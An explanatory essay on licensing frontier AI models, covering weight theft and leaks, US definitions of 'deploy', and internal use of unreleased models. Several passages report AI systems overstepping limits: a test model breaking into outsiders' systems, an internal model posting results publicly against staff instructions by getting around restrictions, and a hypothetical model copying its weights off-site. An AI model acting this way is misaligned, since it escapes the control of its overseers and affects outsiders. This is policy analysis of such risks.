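# Why AI deployment is hard to define, and how theft and leaks complicate the licensing of frontier models

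## Models, weights and licenses: the background

A deployment license is government permission that a developer must obtain before releasing an artificial intelligence model to others. Researchers and the heads of several AI companies have proposed such licenses for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which laws often identify by the amount of computing used to train them. These licenses are usually compared to the approval of medicines, which a company tests before selling. A trained model differs from a medicine in that it is a computer file, which people can copy, leak or steal, and its developer often uses it internally well before any release. How much a license can control at release therefore depends a good deal on what that file is and who has it.

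### What a trained model is

A language model turns text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The multipliers are the model's weights, or parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this over trillions of words. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the saved weights as effectively a single file somewhere in the lab, and treats obtaining that file as equivalent to having trained the model.

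Training is expensive. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cited figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on the research group Epoch AI's database, shows that by July 2026 the most expensive run had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4. These are rough estimates, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a steeper growth rate than these figures imply, 3.5 times a year.

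A final training run follows many trial runs and accounts for a minority of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Anyone who obtains the finished weights benefits from all that work without having done it.

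Running the model costs very little compared with training it. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone with the weights also needs computers and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, though RAND noted that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A home computer is seldom powerful enough, but cloud companies rent out suitable machines. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, a draft analysis, puts the rent for running Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about $29,000 a month. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would rent the machines for more than two centuries. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and one set of machines can serve only a limited number of users at once, but the gap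 is very large however it is calculated.

Copying is cheaper still. Take a model of one trillion parameters and suppose that each parameter occupies one byte, which is eight bits. The file is then a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

to send it, or about two hours and thirteen minutes.

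Real files confirm this. The programmer Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) gives the size of Kimi K2 as 958.52 gigabytes, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905*, the page for a later version, lists an 8-bit storage format. A bigger model does not necessarily take proportionally longer to send, because developers can store each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a 4-bit format, about half a byte per weight. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports a download of 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours at the same speed. Outsiders cannot do this calculation exactly for the leading closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing theirs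 for several of their largest models.

RAND was more hopeful, concluding that a terabyte leaving the building is easier to notice and stop than a short document. If a company capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at ten megabits per second, copying a terabyte out over the network would take more than nine days. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file, so the company can give them an interface that returns answers but never the weights. These are good reasons to think that theft is preventable, but they only help a company that has set up the limits, and a cap on network traffic would not stop an insider from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

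### Access to a service and access to the file

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With access through an application programming interface (API), a customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. With open weights, the developer posts the weights online and anyone may download them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale of access to models. It starts with fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use at all, followed by chatbot apps, ordinary API access, and API access with fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples. The last two levels are open-weight models and fully open models, whose developers also publish the data and code. Much of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight. API access was the most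 common arrangement in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted.

For licensing, the most important distinction is whether a model stays on the developer's servers or leaves them, because that determines whether anyone can later withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to risk, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or discontinue the model. Anthropic did the last of these in June 2026, when it disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer to comply with a US government order, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports.

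A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once others have downloaded them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Kimi K3, for example, is available both as a paid service and as a download. If Moonshot shut down the service, every copy of the 1.56-terabyte file on other people's machines would still work. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that stop a model from doing certain things. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

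Keeping weights closed has drawbacks, because people who have the weights can run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language, audit it independently and avoid depending on a handful of companies. The proposal for tiered access acknowledges these benefits and would keep weights closed only for frontier models.

### What a license is

In this context, a license is government permission that someone must have before starting an activity. The word can cause confusion because Moonshot also publishes its models under "licenses", which are private terms of use that no official has approved. The one for Kimi K2, for instance, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name.

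Registration is a weaker requirement than a license. A developer tells the government what it is training or holding, and carries on without waiting for an answer. This gives the regulator information it needs for almost any other kind of rule, but no power to refuse. Penalties after the fact also leave the developer free to start, and an authority fines it if it later finds that the developer breached the standard set by law. Under a license, the developer must show that it meets the standard before it can start. In practice governments combine these tools. A license holder usually has to file regular reports, and can lose the license for breaking the rules.

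Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives the standard argument for requiring permission in advance rather than relying on fines and lawsuits, which are less trouble for everyone. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. The argument is persuasive, but only for harms of that size. Payment afterwards may work well enough for smaller harms, and a licensing rule would delay many harmless products to stop a few bad ones.

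Drug approval is the usual model for a deployment license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that just as a company may sell a drug only after proper testing, a developer would need to show that it complied with a set of safety standards before widely deploying a new frontier model. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal, calling for an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the test to deploy in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports.

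### What a deployment license assumes

The comparison with drugs works only if three things hold for AI models as well.

1. The developer decides when the model leaves. A drug company without approval can keep its pills in the warehouse. If a thief takes a box, the thief has one box and still cannot make the drug. Someone who takes a model's weights can run the model and make as many copies as they like.

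2. Nothing of consequence happens earlier. Pills in a warehouse have no effect on anybody. A model on its developer's servers may already be doing useful or dangerous work, with no customer involved.

3. The government can withdraw its permission with effect. When a drug loses approval, the company stops shipping it and the stock runs out. A developer can switch off a model that it serves through an API in much the same way. With open weights, an order to stop binds the developer, while the copies stay in use. A license to publish weights is, in effect, a decision that a regulator gets to make once.

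### The 2023 diagnosis

Doubts about these assumptions are nearly as old as the proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with 24 authors, including academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper supported government oversight of frontier models and considered licensing as one way to enforce it. It also explained why a deployment license might not be enough by itself.

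The abilities of a frontier model can spread quickly to people whom no regulator can reach, which Anderljung and colleagues called the "proliferation problem". Because a model costs so much to make and so little to run, far more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. They described several ways the abilities can spread. A developer may publish the weights, or a rival may reproduce the result, which at that time commonly happened within one or two years. Someone may also steal the weights, possibly before the model is deployed.

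Their examples of proliferation differ in how much they matter for licensing. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Outside researchers took two years to match and publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week of its announcement. They cautioned that these cases were not necessarily typical and that some were benign. A leak or theft bypasses the license altogether. Reproduction does less damage to a licensing system, at least within one country, because a rival that trains its own model would need its own license to deploy it.

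The problem is worse because developers cannot test for every ability, and users keep finding new ones after release. The weights may therefore already be out by the time a regulator discovers that it should have kept the model contained.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why requiring a license only for deployment "may be inadequate". First, a model can be stolen or leaked before its developer deploys it, which makes a check at release too late. Second, developers tend to use a model on a small scale first, with paid testers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Third, some models may never be released. A company could use a model to develop intellectual property and sell that instead, so it would never trigger the license requirement. These cases undermine the assumptions that developers control the release of their models and that nothing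 important happens before it. Anderljung and colleagues separately advised developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not publishing its weights until doing so appeared sufficiently safe.

They concluded cautiously that licenses for development might be "a useful complement" to licenses for deployment, and could require measures such as protection against theft. A year later, *Certified Safe* took a firmer position. It argued for approval before training begins, because a foreign state could steal a model that nobody had used yet.

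Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing of either kind was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation looked inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met that test, and they warned that licensing those models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Their case for licensing also depended on the cost of training, because a scheme would be easier to run while only a few organizations could afford to train a frontier model. If millions of people could train one, they thought governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to build defenses against dangerous uses.

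## How American laws and bills define deployment

A government has to define deployment before it can license it. Anderljung and colleagues warned that the boundary of deployment is blurry. American legislators have since defined the term several times, mostly in disclosure laws. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a report about it but doesn't need permission to deploy it. A legislature that wanted to require a license would probably borrow these definitions, and the license would then apply only to what they count as deployment.

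*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on drafting AI laws, describes how unclear definitions harm both companies and the public. Companies that cannot tell whether a rule applies to them may do more than it requires or break it by accident. The paper is about the term "frontier model", but an unclear definition of "deploy" would cause the same problems.

### Third parties and custody

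Under the most common American definition, deployment depends on who receives the model. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI legislation). The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

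The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, has a slightly wider exception, for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. A university group that studies how a model works, without testing it for its developer, fits this exception more easily than those in the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as substantially harmonized and as amounting to a national standard, since developers release frontier models across the whole country.

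A bill in Congress would make that standard federal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, repeats California's definition and adds only that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. If Congress does not pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and somebody must introduce it again.

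Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined deployment differently in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate on the day California enacted SB 53. Under their bill, to deploy an advanced system is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". The definition gives open-source release as an example and has no exception for testing.

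More depends on the word "deploy" in S. 2938 than in the other texts. Under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without taking part in a Department of Energy evaluation program, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. This is close to a license, but falls short of one because the bill gives the department no explicit power to reject a model that does badly in the tests. A developer meets the condition by taking part and handing over whatever the department requests.

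None of these texts defines "third party" or "custody". The lack of a definition for "third party" matters most for laboratories that belong to large corporate groups. The state laws define an "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but they use the term only for adding up revenue. If a laboratory lends its model to a sister company that sells advertising, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that company is a third party.

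The word "custody" makes it unclear whether the Senate bill treats a paid API, the most ordinary case, as deployment, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The bill's phrase could mean access for people outside the company, which would include an API, or access to a system that has itself left the developer's custody, which would not. The wider reading is more plausible. If the weights had to leave, the words "otherwise provide access" would add very little, and the senators would have written a testing law that missed the main way companies sell AI. A sentence in the bill could settle the question.

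None of the agencies involved could settle the question by redefining "deploy". Under SB 53, a state department reviews each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "deploy". The Senate bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, subject to a vote in Congress, and the House bill lets an official raise the thresholds for computing power and company size. The legislatures expected technical progress to make their thresholds outdated, but apparently did not expect it to affect the meaning of "deploy".

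### The version that counted a developer's own use

New York's legislature once passed a definition that covered internal deployment. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it "foreseeably available" to third parties. It made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law.

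Under that text, a company would have deployed an unreleased model if its engineers used it to write ordinary business software. The company would first have had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, and it could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

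Even using a model to build its successor might have counted as deployment. The exception for evaluation extended to "other frontier models", but the exception for development mentioned only the model itself. A court that gave weight to this difference would have concluded that using a model to develop another one was not exempt. The definition therefore covered the kind of company that Anderljung and colleagues had worried about, one that profits from a model without ever releasing it.

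New York's wider definition was in force, on paper, for only about a week. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a replacement with legislators. The original was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, or around March 19, 2026. The governor signed the replacement on March 27, which repealed the wider definition and adopted California's wording.

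The drafters of the present laws knowingly left internal use out of "deploy". The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and elsewhere they mention a decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Because the laws twice list use separately from deployment, a court would find it hard to interpret "deploy" as including internal use. Companies have other duties concerning internal use under these laws, but those duties do not depend on whether a model is deployed.

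The narrower word suits the report it triggers, because the developer must list the languages a model supports, its intended uses and a way for people to get in touch, and this information is of little use if the model has no outside users. The case for the narrower word is weaker for a license, which is meant to prevent harm, because a model can do harm without having customers.

### Nine situations

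The table applies the wording of each definition to nine situations and shows whether the original developer counts as deploying the model. California, New York as amended, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act share a column because their definitions differ so little. "Unclear" means that a court could decide either way.

| Situation | State laws and FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | New York's original text (repealed) |
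|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model for ordinary work | No. Staff are not a third party. | No. The model stays in the developer's custody. | Yes. Using a model was deploying it. |
| Contractors test the model | No. Evaluation is the primary purpose. | Unclear. There is no exception for testing, but the ban covers only systems deployed for use in commerce. | No. Evaluation was exempt. |
| Selected partners get early access | Yes, if they get it mainly for their own work. Unclear if they also test it. | Probably yes, for the same reason as a paid API. | Yes, if they get it for their own work. Unclear if they also test it. |
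| Customers pay for an API | Yes. They are third parties and they use the model. | Probably yes, but unclear, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. | Yes, for the same reason as today. |
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes. Anyone can use and copy the model. | Yes. The definition names open-source release. | Yes. Anyone could use and copy the model. |
| An approved recipient leaks the weights | No. The recipient acts, not the developer, though the earlier handover may count. | No, for the same reason. The earlier handover probably counts. | Unclear. A careless handover might make a model "foreseeably available" to others. |
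| A thief takes the weights from the servers | No. The developer has not made the model available. | No. The definition requires an action by the developer. | No. The act listed theft separately, as a safety incident. |
| A rival trains its own model on the outputs | No new deployment. The rival receives answers and never the model. | No new deployment, for the same reason. | No new deployment, for the same reason. |
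| A model under test acts on an outsider's computers | Probably no. The outsider gets no access to the model. Unclear if the model copies its weights there. | Probably no. Unclear if the weights leave the developer's custody. | Probably no, because evaluation was exempt. Unclear if the activity goes beyond the test. |

The definitions work well for ordinary commerce. Published weights are easy to classify, and an API is hard to classify only under the Senate bill. The definitions are harder to apply in the rows where the developer has not decided to release anything, or says it has not.

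### Theft and leaks

Under all of these definitions, a developer must act to deploy a model, and a developer whose weights are stolen has only failed to prevent the theft. The state laws also require a report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a company cannot meet that deadline for a theft it does not know about.

A law that counted theft as deployment would achieve little, because it would make the developer guilty of releasing a model without a report or a license when it never had the chance to apply. It makes more sense to require developers to guard the weights and report their loss. American laws and bills contain rules of both kinds, which apply whether or not anyone deploys the model.

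A leak is harder to classify because the developer chose to give somebody the weights. Suppose a company sends its weights to a university so that researchers can test the model, and a student posts them online. The exception for evaluation covers the company's transfer. The student is not a frontier developer and so owes no report for posting them. Under California's definition, no developer has deployed the model, even though anyone can now download the weights.

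The two less common definitions work better in this case. Because S. 2938 has no exception for testing, sending the weights to the university would probably be a deployment, and the company would already have to be in the federal program. New York's original text included the word "foreseeably", so a prosecutor could have argued that a company that gave weights to hundreds of people without any controls had made them foreseeably available to everybody else. The courts would have had to decide how careless the company had to be.

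The definitions assume that a model stays where it is until a person sends it elsewhere, so they are even harder to apply to a model that escapes from a test. For example, a model that can operate computers might break into another company's server while its developer is testing it. That company would suffer the effects but could not use, modify or copy the model, so the developer would not have made it available to a third party. If the model also copied its own weights onto the server, the company would have the file, but it is doubtful that the developer "made" the file available by setting up a test that went wrong.

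### How much testing the exception covers

A definition of deployment needs some exception for testing. Large developers' published reports must summarize the results of their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. If giving an evaluator access to a model counted as deployment, the report would be due before the evaluator could do the work it has to describe.

The exception in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is much wider than that purpose requires. It doesn't limit the number of testers, how long they can keep their access, or how much the developer can charge them. A developer could give a model to 100,000 people, call it a research preview, record their conversations to find faults, and claim that evaluation was the primary purpose. That claim might be true, but it would make little difference to public safety, because the testers could misuse the model regardless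 of why they were given access.

It is also unclear whose purpose counts. A bank might receive an unreleased model to look for security holes in its own software and send the developer notes on how well the model worked. The developer may mainly want the notes, while the bank mainly wants secure software. Grammatically, the purpose is attached to making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts. A skeptical regulator could still examine the contract and ask whether the bank paid, had to report anything, and lost access when the testing ended.

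A separate clause of the FRONTIER Act suggests that its drafters regarded small, private releases as deployment. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may delay publishing its report as long as it sends the report to the Commerce Department. That clause would be unnecessary if access for a few trusted partners always counted as evaluation. It also lets a cautious developer include such partners without reading the evaluation exception too broadly.

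The Senate bill has no exception to argue over. The drawback is modest, since a developer would have to enter the federal program before outsiders tested its model but could then let in as many testers as it liked. However, the ban covers only systems that someone deploys "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer could renew the disagreement about purposes by saying that a test is not a commercial use.

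### Who can deploy a model

A thief might also put the model online or sell access to it. Whether this counts as deployment depends on how each bill or law defines a developer, and the definitions differ sharply.

In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies which only use, host or build on other people's models fall outside New York's law. The same reading excludes someone who steals a model and a website that offers a leaked model for download. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have shorter definitions, which leave slightly more room to argue about whether someone who further trains a model already over the threshold counts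 as a developer.

S. 2938 covers more people because it counts as a developer anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. A thief who retrains a stolen model to remove its safeguards and then publishes it has arguably modified it substantially, and so might be a developer who has deployed it. But a thief who publishes the model unchanged has not designed, coded or modified it, and does not own it. Copying a file is not usually called producing it, though the word could perhaps be stretched that far.

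The ban on deployment does not cover both thieves, even though it begins with the words "no person", because the definition of "deploy" applies only to acts by a developer. This is hard to defend, since the unchanged file may be just as dangerous and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

Few thieves would enroll in a federal testing program, and other laws already punish theft, so the definition matters more for legitimate companies that use a model after it leaks. A company that found a leaked model online, adapted it to its customers' needs and offered it as a service might have to join the program or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. It might not have to join if it offered the model unchanged. This gives companies a reason to leave leaked models as they are, even when changes would make the models safer.

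Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, raises the same question of who the developer is. The original developer deploys nothing new when a rival buys answers through its API to train a model. The rival deploys that model when it releases it, but the present laws apply only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a distilled model may take far fewer. New York's original text also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. However, the duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so they would not have applied to a newcomer that spent $6 million on a single distilled model.

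### When a changed model counts as a new one

After releasing a model, developers continue to retrain it, add tools, and loosen or tighten its filters, and they sometimes publish weights they had kept on their servers. A law that applies at deployment has to specify which of these changes trigger its requirements again.

The three state laws require a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but they do not define that second phrase. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a change is big enough. Smaller frontier developers must also file a report for a substantially modified model, but they do not have to publish a framework, so they have no stated test. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that California also left "material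 modification" undefined, the kind of change to a framework that requires a developer to publish its reasons.

Letting developers write their own test is risky because a company in a hurry would prefer a test that few updates meet. The test is public and the company must follow it, which provides some protection. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state office that administers the law can also make rules to implement it, and could use that power to define "substantial change."

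The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in "how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days from the bill's passage to write more detailed criteria. *Legal Considerations* recommends this approach for definitions in general, with the legislature providing the main definition and an agency filling in the technical detail and keeping it current.

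The difference between the state and federal wording can determine whether a developer must file a new report. Suppose a developer has sold access to a model through an API for a year and then publishes the weights without changing them. On a literal reading of the state laws, the developer owes no new report because the model is neither new nor a "modified version", even though publishing the weights can't be reversed. Under the House bill, releasing the weights is expressly a substantial modification, so the developer would have to report again.

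The House bill has the opposite weakness. If a developer retrains a model to be much better at finding security holes and offers it through the same API at the same price, the developer has not obviously changed how the model is deployed. The retrained model may count as "new", but the bill does not define that word either. A careful drafter would combine the two approaches and cover a significant change in either the model or people's access to it.

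Lawmakers have also tried using numerical thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That is 30 percent of the 10²⁶ operations that defined the original covered model. *Legal Considerations* explains that a computing threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the amount of computing before training begins and others can check it. But the amount of computing only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates the risk. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing, and publishing its weights takes no further training.

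An analysis by the California State Assembly records a much broader term, "post-training modification", which meant changing a model's capabilities "by any means". That wording would cover small but dangerous changes and a great many harmless ones.

The current laws do use a number for a related purpose. In deciding whether a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, a developer has to add its later training to the original run. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, the total is

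8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The model was below the threshold at its first release and is above it after the update. The company must file its first report when it gives outsiders the updated version. Using the update only internally does not count as deployment, however much the model has changed.

The choice of test would matter more for a license than for a report. A developer can write a short report every time it updates a model, but if it needed approval for each change, it might have to wait to fix a safety fault that users had just found. If only new models needed approval, the developer could get a license for one version and gradually replace it with one that no official had examined.

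## What models do before they are released

Under California's definition, which the other state laws and the FRONTIER Act largely share, deployment begins when a developer gives a model to outsiders for something other than developing or evaluating it. By then, the model has usually been in use for some time. Developers widen access in stages, starting with their own staff, and the early stages matter more now that models can do long tasks without supervision.

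### From snapshots to selected partners

A developer can have a usable model before training finishes. It saves the weights at intervals during the run, and each saved copy, called a snapshot or checkpoint, is a model that people can use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report on tests and abilities released with the model in February, describes staff using snapshots during training. In January, an early version of the same model broke into outsiders' systems during a test. Anthropic discovered this seven months later.

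OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public in March 2023, and spent the time on testing and safety work with help from outside experts. The delay had little effect on anyone else, because GPT-4 mostly answered questions that people typed. OpenAI's long-running models of 2026 can work by themselves for hours, days or even weeks, so six months of internal use now involves much more activity.

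Developers usually then give outside testers access to the model. These include contractors hired to build and run tests, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, although the announcement then disappeared from the department's website. When testing hacking ability, developers commonly remove some of the safeguards so that they can measure everything the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Contractors may therefore have access to a more dangerous version of the model than any customer will get.

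Some models then go to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic tested the model internally while giving it to a very small group of outsiders, whose feedback persuaded it to launch the model only to chosen organizations. These included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which were supposed to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* puts the value of the free access Anthropic offered for such work at $100 million.

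California's law would probably treat this launch as deployment, because the partners used the model for their own work. Earlier access by a very small group is harder to classify, because Anthropic wanted that group's feedback. Some outsiders also used Mythos Preview without permission, despite the restriction.

A developer can also release some of a model's abilities before others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026 OpenAI announced it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The same weights would then be sold to the public in one form and tested under restrictions in another. A license for the model would have to specify which forms it allowed, and for whom.

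### Work without customers

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Understanding AI suggested that companies might begin to routinely keep their best models for internal use. Four months later, Anthropic described such a model in a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company called it "Model 2" and had no plans to release it. Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time, and staff were using both "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data.

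These uses help explain why a model can matter a great deal without being sold. Developers train models partly on text that other models have written, so if Model 2's data goes into training, it will influence products under another name. A model can also influence later products through the code it writes. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. That figure doesn't separate released from unreleased versions of Claude, and it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did. Still, a flaw in that code could end up in the systems that train and guard the next model.

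OpenAI also uses AI to speed up its own research. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company said it aims to build an automated AI researcher and argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving progress inside the laboratories. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

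None of this work requires a customer, so a license required at release would not cover it. If a developer's internal model helps train its successor, the developer may have switched to the successor by the time an official finishes examining the first model.

Unreleased models have also had effects outside their companies. In the spring of 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. These proofs are benign examples of the arrangement that worried Anderljung and colleagues, in which a model's products leave the company while the model stays inside it.

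The unreleased model that disproved the Erdős conjecture also affected outsiders in a way OpenAI had not intended, by passing a research result to competitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to post on a public website, and the model did that instead, getting around restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the new method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. Nobody was hurt, and the contest probably benefited.

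### The debate over keeping models internal

On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report, based on more than two dozen sources, about employees' concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that the public could safely be given the companies' unreleased models, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise under consideration that would offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public full access.

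In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz, pressed for action, and Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

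The report relies on anonymous sources, and it is hard to tell how many employees hold each view. Anthropic's reply is more useful as evidence because the company has nothing to gain by saying that its own unreleased models are unsafe. The reply also shows an incentive problem with requiring a license for release but not for internal use. A developer whose model is too dangerous to get a license could still use it internally for research, so a strict deployment license might increase the internal use of the models that an official would have refused.

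### Research or deployment

Several groups had argued in 2025 that rules should cover internal use. In January, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR pointed out that a thief can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can do harm if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Testing just before release comes too late for any of these dangers, so METR wanted developers to assess risks earlier, including before using a model internally, and to be more open about what they have.

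In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, and found almost no rules for that period. They had two main fears. A company could assign a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues unintended aims, to AI research, where it could influence its successors before anybody noticed. A company with a large private lead could also gather a great deal of power out of public view.

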